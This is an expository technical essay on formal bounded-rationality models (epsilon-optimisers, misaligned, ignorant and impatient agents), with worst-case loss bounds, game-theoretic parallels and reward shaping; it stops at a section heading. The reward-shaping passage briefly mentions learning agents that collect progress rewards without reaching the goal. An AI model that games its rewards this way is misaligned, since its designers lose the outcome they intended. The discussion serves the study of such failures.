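# Formal models of bounded rationality for agents that maximise expected discounted utility

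## The ideal agent and four ways of falling short of it

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. The usual ideal is an agent that maximises expected discounted utility. Such an agent scores each possible future by how good it is, counting later benefits somewhat less than earlier ones. It weights each score by the probability of that future and always takes the action with the highest total. No real agent does this exactly. Bounded rationality, a term that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, covers the many ways of falling short. A formal model of bounded rationality sets a limit on how far short an agent may fall, and can be used to calculate how much utility the agent can lose as a result.

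One such model comes from two papers. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a perfect agent and proves that being able to modify itself does it no harm if it foresees the consequences and judges them by its present goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) adds errors of limited size to this agent. This section describes the perfect agent first because each error is measured as a departure from it.

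### The agent and its environment

At each discrete time step, the agent picks an action *a* from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept *e*, also from a finite set, which the agent observes. The history *h* is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including histories that never occur. In this theory, an agent is its policy, so two machines that work differently inside but have the same policy count as the same agent.

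Reinforcement learning readers will be more familiar with the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto describe in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. In that model, the agent receives a state containing everything about the past that affects the future. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption and let percepts depend on anything in the history, so a mistake at step 3 can have its first consequence at step 3,000. Learning requires nothing extra in the model, because an agent that improves with experience is still following a single policy, which prescribes different actions after different experiences.

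The ideal agent's choices depend on a utility function, a belief and a discount factor.

The utility function *u* assigns each history a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the latest step was. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this number is a reward that arrives as part of the percept. In the general version, it can also depend on the agent's own actions and anything earlier in the history. The range is mostly a convention, because one can rescale any utility with fixed upper and lower limits to fit it. But it excludes utility per step that grows so fast that the future as a whole would have infinite value.

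The belief ρ gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the action. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of any finite stretch of the future under a given policy. ρ assigns every percept a positive probability after every history, so the agent never observes something it had ruled out. The correct belief, ρ*, also consists of probabilities, so the ideal agent knows the correct odds of each possible next percept but not which one will occur.

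### Discounting, the ceiling and the horizon

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which utility loses weight with each step of delay. If u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on are the utilities of successive steps, the total is

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + γ³u₄ + …

Van Roy (2025) explains in *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 03* that rewards are discounted because an infinite sum of undiscounted rewards is typically infinite or undefined, and many policies then tie at infinity. Tětek and colleagues add that uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks, and that planning far ahead may be too hard to compute. They concede that discounting fits poorly with longtermism, the view that the far future matters a great deal in its own right.

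Using powers of γ, rather than some other decreasing sequence of weights, keeps the agent's plans consistent over time. The weight of one step relative to the next is the same however far off they are, so a plan that looks best today will still look best when the time comes to carry it out, unless the agent has learnt something in between. Other weights that depend only on the delay lack this property, and Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that they lead to inconsistent policies, in which the agent makes plans that it will later want to abandon.

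Since no step is worth more than 1, no future is worth more than S = 1 + γ + γ² + … . Everything after the first term of this series is γ times the series itself, so S = 1 + γS, and hence

S = 1/(1−γ).

From here on, the correct discount factor is γ* = 0.99, so the maximum value is 100, which corresponds to a perfect score at every step forever. A loss of 1 is as bad as losing a perfect score at the current step.

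The same expression, 1/(1−γ), is also the agent's horizon in steps. Van Roy's notes explain this using an agent that does not discount rewards but may die, surviving after each step with probability γ. The chance that it is still alive to receive a reward *k* steps from now is γᵏ, which is the weight that discounting gives to that reward. Its expected undiscounted total therefore equals the discounted sum, and its average lifespan is 1/(1−γ) steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 plans as though it had a one per cent chance of dying after every step, and so about 100 steps to live.

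Rewards beyond the rule-of-thumb horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, that horizon is 100 steps. The first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, and a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its undiscounted value. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses a stricter horizon, the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the weight. For exponential discounting, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. Covering 99% of the weight takes 459 steps, more than four times the rule-of-thumb horizon.

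Horizons are also easier to compare than discount factors. Discount factors of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 look similar, but their horizons are 33, 50 and 100 steps. For this reason, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) used the horizon instead of γ to predict how much training a learner needs before it switches strategies. A linear formula in the horizon and one other setting fitted the results closely (R² = 0.993).

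### The value of a history and of an action

The value of a history under a policy, V^π(h), is the discounted utility that the agent can expect from that point on if it follows π. The value of an action, Q^π(h, a), is what it can expect if it takes action *a* now and follows π afterwards. Each defines the other:

Q^π(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ·V^π(hae) ]

V^π(h) = Q^π(h, π(h))

Here *hae* is the history *h* extended by the action *a* and the percept *e*, and E averages over the possible percepts according to the belief. The value of an action is its utility at this step plus γ times the value of the history it leads to. (Tětek and colleagues omit the γ from the first equation. The version above comes from Everitt and colleagues and, unlike the other, agrees with the definition of value as a discounted sum.) V* and Q* are the highest values that any policy attains, and an optimal policy attains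 V* at every history.

Discounting restarts at each history. The agent at step 1,000 gives that step full weight, so its prospects can still be worth up to 100, though they would be worth almost nothing if discounted back to step 1.

A small example shows the equations at work. Suppose that an agent runs a machine whose output is worth 0.59 per step. At the first step, and only then, it may keep the machine for good or replace it. Replacement costs that whole step's output. The new machine then either works perfectly, for utility 1 at every later step, or never works, for utility 0, and the first percept reveals which. The correct probability that it works is 0.6. Then

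Q*(keep) = 0.59 × 100 = 59

Q*(replace) = 0 + 0.99 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0) = 59.4

The ideal agent replaces the machine. An agent that keeps it has a value loss of 0.4, which is the best attainable value minus the value its own policy attains, both calculated using the correct utility, belief and discount factor. Some presentations express such figures as fractions of the ceiling. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), for instance, multiplies all returns by 1−γ, which would turn the 59.4 into 0.594. The conversion matters when discount factors differ, because a loss of 0.4 is trivial when the ceiling is 100 but not when it is 2.

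### Four deviations

Tětek and colleagues consider four ways in which an agent can depart from the ideal:

- An ε-optimiser has the right utility function, belief and discount factor, but may choose actions whose value is up to ε below the best.
- An ε-misaligned agent optimises perfectly, but its utility per step is off by up to ε.
- An ε-ignorant agent optimises perfectly, but its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to ε.
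- An impatient agent optimises perfectly, but its discount factor is lower than the correct one.

They leave out the agent that discounts too little, reasoning that long-term optimisation is hard and an agent is therefore more likely to discount too much.

Suppose each agent faces the choice about the machine, and each error is 0.01. The misaligned agent rates the old machine's output at 0.60 instead of 0.59. The ignorant agent gives the new machine a 0.59 chance of working instead of 0.60. The impatient agent has γ = 0.98. The table shows the two options as each agent sees them.

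| Agent | Keep | Replace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 59 | 59.4 | replace |
| 0.01-optimiser | 59 | 59.4 | replace |
| 0.01-misaligned | 60 | 59.4 | keep |
| 0.01-ignorant | 59 | 58.41 | keep |
| Impatient (γ = 0.98) | 29.5 | 29.4 | keep |

The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents all keep the old machine, and each loses 0.4 by the correct standard, so the choice alone does not reveal which error caused it. The 0.01-optimiser chooses correctly, but this does not show that imperfect optimisation is the mildest fault, because the four errors are measured in different units. An optimiser's ε is an amount of value, out of a possible 100, and a tolerance of 0.01 rules out a choice that loses 0.4. An optimiser with a tolerance of 0.4 could also have kept the old machine. A misaligned agent's ε is an amount of utility at one step, out of a possible 1, and the error can recur at every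 step. An ignorant agent's ε is a probability. An impatient agent's error is a gap between discount factors, which here halves the horizon from 100 steps to 50.

Tětek and colleagues group the deviations under two headings. The ε-optimiser exhibits bounded optimisation, meaning that it has good knowledge but chooses imperfectly. The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents exhibit bounded knowledge, meaning that they choose perfectly given a wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or a wrong discount factor, respectively. "Knowledge" is a slightly odd word here, because an agent with the wrong utility function need not be mistaken about any fact. Its goals are wrong by someone else's standard, which for Tětek and colleagues is that of human beings. The word makes sense only if one thinks of the agent as holding inaccurate copies of someone else's utility function and discount factor.

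The grouping reflects how tightly each model constrains the agent's behaviour. Once its utility function, belief and discount factor are fixed, a bounded-knowledge agent can choose freely only between tied options, and it behaves as an ideal agent would on a slightly different problem. An ε-optimiser can deviate at any decision, provided its policy stays within the tolerance, and its lapses may be random, systematic or even malicious. The definition doesn't specify why the agent errs or how often.

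The scheme also bounds the size of the agents' errors without limiting their computation. The ignorant agent, for example, finds the exact optimum of an infinite planning problem, but uses the wrong probabilities.

### What a worst-case bound establishes

Most of the results about these agents are worst-case bounds. An upper bound is an amount that the loss never exceeds, for any agent that meets the definition and any environment and utility function that the model allows. To show that the bound is tight, one constructs an agent and environment in which the loss reaches it, exactly or up to a stated constant factor.

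A tight worst-case bound gives a guarantee but predicts typical performance poorly. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, illustrates this with the simplex method, a procedure from the 1940s for optimising a linear function under linear constraints. It takes exponential time on contrived problems but is fast on the problems that people actually have. The ellipsoid method has a far better worst-case guarantee but is not competitive in practice, so anyone who chose between the two on their guarantees would choose the wrong one. The same caution applies to ranking the four deviations by the largest loss each can cause. Such a ranking is right for a designer who needs an assurance that holds in any environment, but it may be quite wrong about which deviation does most damage in typical environments.

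Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds "do not imply that every such agent will actually perform this poorly". They chose the worst case because they wanted to know whether formal guarantees are available for powerful autonomous systems, which an average over environments would not show.

A second limitation is that the definitions of misalignment and ignorance require the error to stay within ε at every history. An agent whose probabilities are almost always right to within 0.01, but off by 0.3 in one very unusual situation, is not 0.01-ignorant, so the bound for ε = 0.01 does not cover it. The analysis is thus rather demanding of the agent, as well as pessimistic about the environment. Tětek and colleagues allow that a distribution of errors in which large ones are rare might be more realistic. They conjecture that losses would depend on the size of the errors in much the same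 way under many such models.

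## Choosing actions within a fixed gap of the best

An ε-optimiser has the right utility function, belief and discount factor, and still chooses imperfectly. Tětek and colleagues make the idea exact in their Definition 3. An agent with policy π is an ε-optimiser for the history *h* if

Q(h, π(h)) ≥ sup Q(h, π′(h)) − ε

Here "sup", the supremum, is the highest value that any policy π′ attains or approaches. With ε = 1, the agent may fall short of the best by up to 1 out of a possible 100. How much protection this gives depends on what we take the inequality to compare, and when.

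### What the inequality compares

Calculating a value requires a utility function, a belief and a discount factor. For a pure ε-optimiser, the agent's own versions of these are the same as the correct ones, but for other agents they may differ. An agent with wrong beliefs, for example, can optimise perfectly according to those beliefs but poorly according to the correct ones. When the two versions differ, Tětek and colleagues specify the utility function or belief with respect to which the agent is an ε-optimiser.

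The Q in the inequality has no superscript to show which policy the agent follows after its action. This is deliberate. Definition 3 belongs to a model of self-modification in which every action includes a choice of policy for the next step. The action therefore settles how the agent will go on, and Everitt and colleagues, who built the model, note that a superscript would be superfluous. For an agent that cannot modify itself, the superscript has to go back in, and the condition becomes

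V^π(h) ≥ V*(h) − ε

The test compares the agent's policy with other whole policies, not just with other actions at *h*, so ε limits the value lost over the entire remaining future. An agent that makes the best choice now still fails if its later choices lower the value at *h* by more than ε.

The inequality also applies to one history at a time, and Tětek and colleagues are inconsistent about which histories must satisfy it. They introduce ε-optimisers as agents that lose at most ε "in any situation they could get into (that is, for any history)", but their main theorem assumes this only for the empty history, before the agent has acted. Their proof that losses grow for self-modifying agents depends on this weaker assumption.

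The two versions of ε-optimality describe rather different agents. An agent is ε-optimal from the start if its expected discounted utility, measured from the first step, is within ε of the maximum. It is ε-optimal at every history if, at each history, its expected discounted utility over the remaining future is within ε of the maximum achievable from there, with discounting restarted at that point.

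### Distant and unlikely disasters

Suppose that an agent will lose *L* at step *t*, in a situation that arises with probability *p*. From the first step, this loss counts for only

p × γ^(t−1) × L

An agent that is ε-optimal from the start can therefore do something terrible, provided that it happens late enough or rarely enough.

Tětek and colleagues give an example of an agent that is ε-optimal at first but later acts as badly as possible. The agent has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the environment always returns the same percept. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the agent takes the good action for 459 steps and the bad one forever after. At the first step, its value loss is 0.99⁴⁵⁹ × 100, or about 0.99, so it is 1-optimal at that step. At step 460, its value loss is 100, the maximum possible. The agent in their construction rewrites its policy at every step, but a single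 fixed policy can prescribe the same actions.

Another published example involves an unlikely disaster. The first percept is a rare one with probability ε(1−γ), which is 0.01 here, and a common one otherwise. After either percept, the agent's next action decides whether every later step is worth 1 or 0. An agent that chooses well after the common percept and badly after the rare one loses 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 in expectation, again within the tolerance. If the rare percept arrives, the agent loses all later reward. (The published version mistakenly swaps the two percepts, so its agent chooses badly after the common one and would lose about 98.) Lowering ε does not prevent this kind of failure, because the same construction works with a correspondingly rarer percept.

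Neither agent is 1-optimal at every history, or even 99-optimal.

The earlier machine example shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Keeping the old machine loses 0.4, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 has to replace it if the choice comes at the first step. If the only chance to replace it came at step 369, an agent that was 0.01-optimal from the start could keep the old machine, because 0.4 discounted over 368 steps is just under 0.01. An agent that was 0.01-optimal at every history would have to replace it whenever the chance came.

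Which version to choose depends on why the agent discounts. If later utility really matters less, a disaster at step 460 is minor when seen from step 1, and Tětek and colleagues accept that it need not worry anyone who cares only about discounted utility. But they think designers are more likely to discount only because planning far ahead is hard. Those designers still care about step 460 when it comes, so they need the stronger guarantee.

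### The same distinction in game theory

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can gain by changing only their own. In an ε-equilibrium, nobody can gain more than ε by doing so. Roy Radner applied ε-equilibrium to cartels in his 1980 paper *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (reprinted 2009). In his model, a fixed number of firms choose how much to produce in each of a finite number of rounds. Perfect optimisers have trouble sustaining a cartel because each firm would cheat in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Radner showed that if the firms are satisfied with getting close to their best responses, a cartel can last for any given time, as long as the industry's lifetime is large compared to the number of firms.

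Radner's result depends on how he measured "close". In *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003; final version published 2005) pointed out that he discounted a player's gain from deviating to its value at the start of the game. They called his concept an *ex ante* perfect ε-equilibrium and proposed a contemporaneous version, which uses the gain's value at the time of the deviation. Every contemporaneous ε-equilibrium is also an ex ante one, because discounting can only shrink the gain. The two concepts coincide if nobody discounts or if ε is zero.

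With a single player, the contemporaneous condition is the same as being ε-optimal at every history. The ex ante condition is slightly stricter than being ε-optimal from the start, because it applies after every history, however improbable. It therefore gives less weight to distant losses but not to unlikely ones. Mailath and colleagues also mention an intermediate concept, used by Joel Watson in 1994, that covers only histories the players' strategies actually lead to. Those histories are arguably what "any situation they could get into" should mean. The restriction is harmless for a lone agent, because what it would do in situations it never reaches cannot affect its payoff. In a game it can matter a lot, since a threat may work because nobody has to carry it out.

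The clearest example from Mailath and colleagues has one player, who chooses between L and R in each period. L gives a payoff of 0 and continues the game, while R gives a payoff of −1 and ends it. The best policy is to choose L forever, for a total payoff of 0. Suppose that γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and periods are numbered from 0, and that the player chooses L before period 459 and R in that period. Discounted to period 0, the loss is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.0099, so the plan passes the ex ante test. In period 459, however, choosing R gives the player 1 less than choosing L forever. For any ε below 1, the only policy without randomisation that passes the contemporaneous test is therefore to always choose L.

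Making ε smaller barely helps. If ε is reduced by a factor of 100, to 0.0001, the player has to wait twice as long, until period 917, to throw away the 1, but the loss in that period is just as large as before.

Their second illustration is a repeated prisoners' dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Suppose that they play 460 rounds, again with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, and that each cooperates until somebody defects, then defects in every later round. Defecting early gains 1 at once but forfeits 2 in every later round, so the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round. This gains 1, or about 0.0099 when discounted to the first round, which is below ε, so the strategies form an ex ante ε-equilibrium.

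They fail the contemporaneous test, because a player who cooperates in the last round gives up a full 1, whatever the other does. Both must therefore defect in that round and, by the cartel argument, in every earlier one. A tolerance that looks negligible at the start thus makes the difference between cooperation throughout, which is worth about 198 to each player, and constant defection, which is worth nothing. In *Cooperation for pennies*, Conlon (1996) showed that very small amounts of irrationality can also support full cooperation until very near the end of finitely repeated games with smooth payoffs, and that behaviour hardly depends on how much irrationality one assumes. The tolerance makes everyone better off in these games, but it can only reduce the value a lone agent obtains, because that agent has no one to cooperate with.

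Mailath and colleagues prove that the two tests agree in any finite game once ε is small enough, if the players do not randomise. In the 460-round game, for instance, any ε below 0.0098 rules out cooperation on either test. Radner's cartels survive for arbitrarily small ε only because he lets the number of rounds grow as ε shrinks. The agents of Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak have an infinite future, so however small ε is, the tests can disagree about a step far enough away. In infinite games with bounded payoffs, it is still true that any limit of ex ante ε-equilibria as ε goes to zero is an exact equilibrium. In the one-player game, this means that the foolish choice of R moves past any given period as ε shrinks, though it never disappears while ε is positive.

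Valuing the future afresh at each choice is not quite enough by itself, because the effect of a tolerance also depends on the unit of measurement. Mailath and colleagues note that Radner also considered players who evaluate their choices when they make them, but use the undiscounted average payoff over all remaining rounds. A gain of 1 spread over 100 rounds is then 0.01 per round, so with a tolerance of 0.01, two players can cooperate until 100 rounds remain. Multiplying a discounted value by 1−γ, to express it as a fraction of the ceiling, has the same effect. When γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 on that scale is a tolerance of 1 on the scale used here.

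### A gap in each decision

So far, ε has covered the agent's whole remaining future. One could instead limit each decision separately and require the chosen action to be within δ of the best action, assuming optimal play from the next step onwards:

V*(h) − Q*(h, π(h)) ≤ δ

We call the left-hand side the shortfall of the decision. Because we assume optimal play after the decision, the shortfall excludes later mistakes, so each mistake counts once, at the step where the agent makes it.

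These shortfalls add up. Write L(h) for the agent's value loss at *h*, which is V*(h) − V^π(h), and *a* for the action it takes there. Adding and subtracting Q*(h, a) splits the loss into two parts:

L(h) = [V*(h) − Q*(h, a)] + [Q*(h, a) − Q^π(h, a)]

The first bracket is the shortfall of the current decision, so it is at most δ. In the second, both terms begin with the same action, which brings the same utility at this step and the same odds for the next percept. They differ only in what the agent does afterwards. By Everitt and colleagues' equation for Q, the second bracket is therefore γ times the expected value loss at the next history:

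L(h) ≤ δ + γ·E[L(hae)]

Now let M be the largest value loss at any history, or strictly speaking the supremum. It is finite because no value exceeds 1/(1−γ). Since the inequality holds at every history, M ≤ δ + γM, and so

M ≤ δ/(1−γ)

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent can lose up to 0.01 × 100 = 1 in total value. It loses exactly that much if an action worth 1 is available at every step and it always takes one worth 0.99, because every decision is then exactly 0.01 below the best.

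The bound is not multiplied in the other direction. If an agent is ε-optimal at every history, each of its decisions has a shortfall of at most ε, because playing optimally after an action is worth at least as much as what the agent actually does next. "Within 0.01 of the best" can therefore mean a total loss of at most 0.01 if it refers to the agent's future, or at most 1 if it refers to individual decisions. The gloss on Definition 3 refers to the future, since it concerns all the discounted utility the agent will gain.

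The difference matters in practice for an agent that can look only a limited number of steps ahead. Suppose it finds the best plan for the first 459 steps, ignoring everything later, and commits to it. Everitt and colleagues observe that what happens from step *t* onwards can change the discounted total by at most γ^(t−1)/(1−γ). For *t* = 460, this bound is about 0.99, so the agent is 1-optimal from the start, however badly it behaves after the plan runs out.

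The same reasoning gives a much weaker guarantee for an agent that makes a new plan at every step, always looking 459 steps ahead. Each decision may fall short by up to 0.99, and these shortfalls can add up to 99 out of 100. This is an upper limit, and the agent may do far better in practice. Lowering the limit to 1 requires each shortfall to be at most 0.01, which takes a lookahead of 917 steps, about twice as long. The agent is then 1-optimal at every history, not just the first.

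### What the definition leaves open

Definition 3 limits only the loss, so it does not determine which of the near-best actions the agent takes. An agent that always picks the worst permitted action satisfies the definition, as does one that almost always picks the best.

In *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, David Levine makes the corresponding complaint about approximate equilibrium, that it makes too many predictions rather than wrong ones. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Standard theory predicts an offer of about $0.05, but real players commonly offer $5. Levine and Drew Fudenberg calculated that players lost only $0.99 per game on average compared with their best responses. With ε = $0.99, the observed behaviour is an approximate equilibrium, but so is everyone offering $0.05, so the concept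 does little to predict what players will offer.

This weakness matters less to someone who only wants an upper limit on the loss, because they need not know which action the agent will take as long as the utility function covers everything that matters. If the function omits something that matters, two actions with nearly equal values can have very different consequences in the respects it omits, and the agent may choose either.

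The definition also permits very different distributions of errors. Levine distinguishes between a player who consistently earns a bit less than possible and one who occasionally earns a lot less. In the discounted setting, errors can also come early or late. The table lists four patterns for γ = 0.99. All four agents are 1-optimal from the start, but only the first two are 1-optimal at every history.

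| Shortfalls | Value loss at step 1 | Largest value loss at any history |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 at every step | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.63 at step 1 and every 100 steps after that | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| None for 459 steps, then 1 at every step | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 at every step from step 2, with probability 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 |

Even the stronger condition therefore allows an agent to forgo most of a step's utility occasionally. It rules out several such lapses close together, and any single lapse that loses more than ε.

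The definition also doesn't make large errors rarer than small ones. An agent with a tolerance of 1 may lose 0.9 as readily as 0.001. In the voting experiments that *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes, however, participants were more likely to choose wrongly when the mistake lost them little, a pattern that softmax models of choice build in. Tětek and colleagues expect that the analysis would look significantly different for a fully random model, in which errors are negligible on average but vary a good deal. The derivation above suggests that expected value loss would still be the expected discounted sum of the shortfalls, so an agent with a one per cent chance of losing 1 at each step would have the same expected loss as an agent that always loses 0.01. But the first agent has a 63% chance of losing 1 at least once within 100 steps. If a single lapse of that size could be irreversible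 in ways that the utility function doesn't reflect, the two agents are not equally safe.

Finally, the agent need not know its own ε. Tětek and colleagues agree that knowing it would be useful, "at least intuitively", but argue that the agent may not benefit, because "any deliberation about it is subject to the same error" that affects its reasoning about machines.

This regress is a familiar obstacle to theories of bounded rationality. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that one can fit the costs of observation, memory and routine computation into the standard theory of rational choice, at least in principle. What he called truly bounded rationality begins when people do not know the logical implications of what they already know. Designing a good decision rule is itself a decision problem, and often one that is beyond the designer.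 An agent that wanted to calculate its exact value loss would be in this position, since it would need to know the best attainable value, which is usually what it was unable to work out in the first place. (Herbert Simon's satisficer avoids the problem by aiming at a level based on past experience.)

The reply is correct about the definition, since an agent can know its ε, ignore it, and still satisfy the inequality. But the knowledge can still be useful. Suppose an agent can choose either a difficult task worth 60 if it makes no mistakes, or a routine task worth 59.5 in which it can't make any. Its later mistakes in the difficult task will reduce that task's value by 1. If the agent assumes it will play perfectly, it chooses the difficult task and gets 59. If it knows about its mistakes, it chooses the routine task and gets 59.5. The measure of shortfall per decision still counts choosing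 the routine task as an error of 0.5, because that measure assumes perfect play afterwards.

An upper bound on the agent's value loss would also often be enough, and some bounds are easy to calculate. The planner that looks 917 steps ahead can show with a few lines of arithmetic that it loses at most 1, without solving the infinite problem. It could get that arithmetic wrong, but there is no reason to expect such an error to be as likely, or as harmful, as an error in planning. Tětek and colleagues propose studying agents that can reason about their own limitations more precisely than about the rest of the world, and ask whether such agents would be more reluctant to modify themselves.

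## Optimising a slightly wrong utility function

An ε-misaligned agent optimises perfectly, but for a slightly wrong utility function. Tětek and colleagues define the size of the error in their Definition 4. If u* is the correct utility function and u is the agent's, the error of u is

sup |u(h) − u*(h)|

which is the largest gap between the two at any history. An agent is ε-misaligned if this gap is at most ε. Its belief and discount factor are correct.

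With ε = 0.01, a step that the agent rates at 0.60 is really worth between 0.59 and 0.61. In the machine example, the agent lost 0.4 because of an error of this size, and the worst-case loss is five times as large.

### From misjudged values to lost value

The proof starts from Lemma 8, which also applies to agents whose beliefs are wrong. By the lemma, if an agent misjudges the value of every policy by at most η at every history, it loses at most 2η by following the policy that looks best to it.

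Write V for correct values and W for the values that the agent calculates. Let *b* be the policy that is really best and *c* the policy that the agent chooses. Then, at any history *h*,

V^b(h) − η ≤ W^b(h) ≤ W^c(h) ≤ V^c(h) + η

The left-hand inequality holds because the agent underrates the best policy by at most η. The middle one holds because the agent optimises perfectly, so no policy looks better to it than *c*. The right-hand one holds because the agent overrates *c* by at most η. Comparing the two ends gives

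V^b(h) − V^c(h) ≤ 2η

The factor of 2 appears because the agent can underrate the best policy and overrate a worse one at the same time. If two policies are worth 60 and 58 and η is 1, the agent may value both at 59.

The argument works at any history, so the agent is 2η-optimal at every history. This is the stronger of the two guarantees in the previous section.

It remains to find η for a misaligned agent. Under any fixed policy, the wrong utility function changes the utility of each step by at most ε, so it changes the policy's value by at most

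ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ)

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the same figure for reward errors as part of the simulation lemma, a result by Kearns and Singh about planning with an inaccurate model. Doubling it gives Theorem 9 of Tětek and colleagues: an ε-misaligned agent loses at most

2ε/(1−γ)

With the running numbers, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2, out of a maximum of 100. As a share of the maximum, the bound is 2ε for any discount factor, so a longer horizon doesn't make this kind of error proportionally worse.

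### A case that reaches the bound

Tětek and colleagues use a simple environment to show that the bound is tight. It has only one percept, so there is no uncertainty. Action 1 is worth 1 and action 0 is worth 1 − 2ε, or 0.98 with ε = 0.01. The agent's utility function assigns 0.99 to both, an error of only 0.01 for each. The agent is therefore indifferent between them, and the definition allows it to take action 0 every time. If it does, it gets a total of 98 instead of 100.

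A small change to the example removes the tie, so the agent no longer has to break ties as badly as possible. If action 0 is worth 0.9801 and the agent rates it at 0.9901, while still rating action 1 at 0.99, then the agent strictly prefers the worse action and loses 1.99. Making the difference between the two ratings smaller brings the loss as close to 2 as one likes.

A small error in utility per step can also cause a large loss in a single decision, if that decision has lasting consequences. Suppose that the agent chooses irreversibly at the first step between two options, one worth 1 at every later step and the other worth 0.98. If it rates both at 0.99 per step, it may pick the worse one and lose 0.02 × 99 = 1.98.

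### Random errors

In these examples the errors conspire against the agent. Tětek and colleagues also consider what happens if they are random. In their Theorem 10, the agent's utility at each history is either ε too high or ε too low, with equal probability and independently of the errors elsewhere (and cut off at 0 and 1). They put the expected loss at

ε/(2(1−γ))

which is 0.5 with the running numbers, a quarter of the worst case.

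The calculation uses the same environment as before. The agent rates action 1, which is worth 1, at either 0.99 or 1, and action 0, which is worth 0.98, at either 0.97 or 0.99. With probability ¼, both ratings are 0.99. If the agent takes action 0 whenever this happens, it loses 0.02 each time, so its expected loss is 0.005 per step, or 0.5 in total.

The proof covers only this one environment, although the theorem is worded as if every agent with random errors loses this much. If the best action were always better than the others by more than 0.02, and had no lasting consequences, no combination of errors would change the agent's choice and it would lose nothing. The proof also relies on the agent breaking ties badly. An agent that tossed a coin would lose 0.25, and one that favoured action 1 would lose nothing. As before, setting the value of action 0 at 0.9801 turns the tie into a strict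 preference for the worse action, so the expected loss is just under 0.5 however the agent breaks ties.

The number of options also matters. If there were hundreds of actions worth 0.9801, the agent would almost always overrate at least one of them, so it would choose wrongly whenever it underrated the best action. This happens half the time, which makes the expected loss close to 1. But independent errors largely cancel out when an agent evaluates a long stream of utility that it can no longer influence. With γ = 0.99, the standard deviation of the error in the stream's total value is about 0.07, whereas errors that all pointed the same way would add up to 1. Random errors would therefore hardly ever cause a loss as large as the 1.98 that the misaligned agent lost in the irrevocable choice between two ways of life.

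### Large errors that change no choice

Definition 4 compares the numerical values of utility functions, but an agent's choices depend only on how its utility function ranks policies. A utility function can therefore have a large error without causing any loss. Suppose that u* ranges from 0 to 0.7 and the agent's utility function adds 0.3 to it at every step. The error is 0.3, so Theorem 9 allows a loss of up to 60. But the constant adds 30 to the value of every policy, which leaves their ranking unchanged, and the agent loses nothing. Halving every utility doesn't change the agent's choices either, although the error can then be as large as 0.5. For an error of 0.5, the bound is 100, which excludes no possible loss.

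A less obvious harmless change is potential-based shaping. Designers of learning agents often add small rewards for progress towards a goal, and these can backfire if the agent finds a way to collect them without reaching it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a safe way to add them in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Assign a number Φ, the potential, to every state, and whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, add

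γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Over a whole future, the additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on. Each positive term cancels the next negative one. If Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and this is the same for every policy because it depends only on where the agent starts.

For example, let Φ be 0.5 when the agent holds a certain key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key brings a bonus of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Each later step with the key brings a penalty of 0.005, and if the agent keeps the key forever, the discounted penalties total 0.495. Dropping the key brings an immediate penalty of 0.5. Either way, the bonus and penalties cancel, so the agent gains only the key's real benefits. But its utility function is off by as much as 0.5, which again makes the bound of Theorem 9 useless.

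Ng and his co-authors also proved that any change not of this form, apart from positive rescaling, can lead to a suboptimal policy in some environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that adding a constant *c* at every step is of this form, because it is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ−1).

Theorem 9 still holds in these cases, but its bound is loose. The agent would behave identically under any rescaled or shaped version of its utility function, so we can tighten the bound by applying the theorem to the version closest to u*. For the agent with the key, that version is u* itself, and the bound on its loss is zero.

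The opposite problem is harder to fix. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close and still rank all policies in opposite orders, as a tiny reward and its negative do. In the example with 0.9801, the agent's utility function is within 0.01 of the correct one everywhere, but the agent prefers the wrong action and so follows the worst possible policy in that environment. That policy is still worth 98.01, and the loss is small only because very little was at stake.

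### Distances that ignore harmless changes

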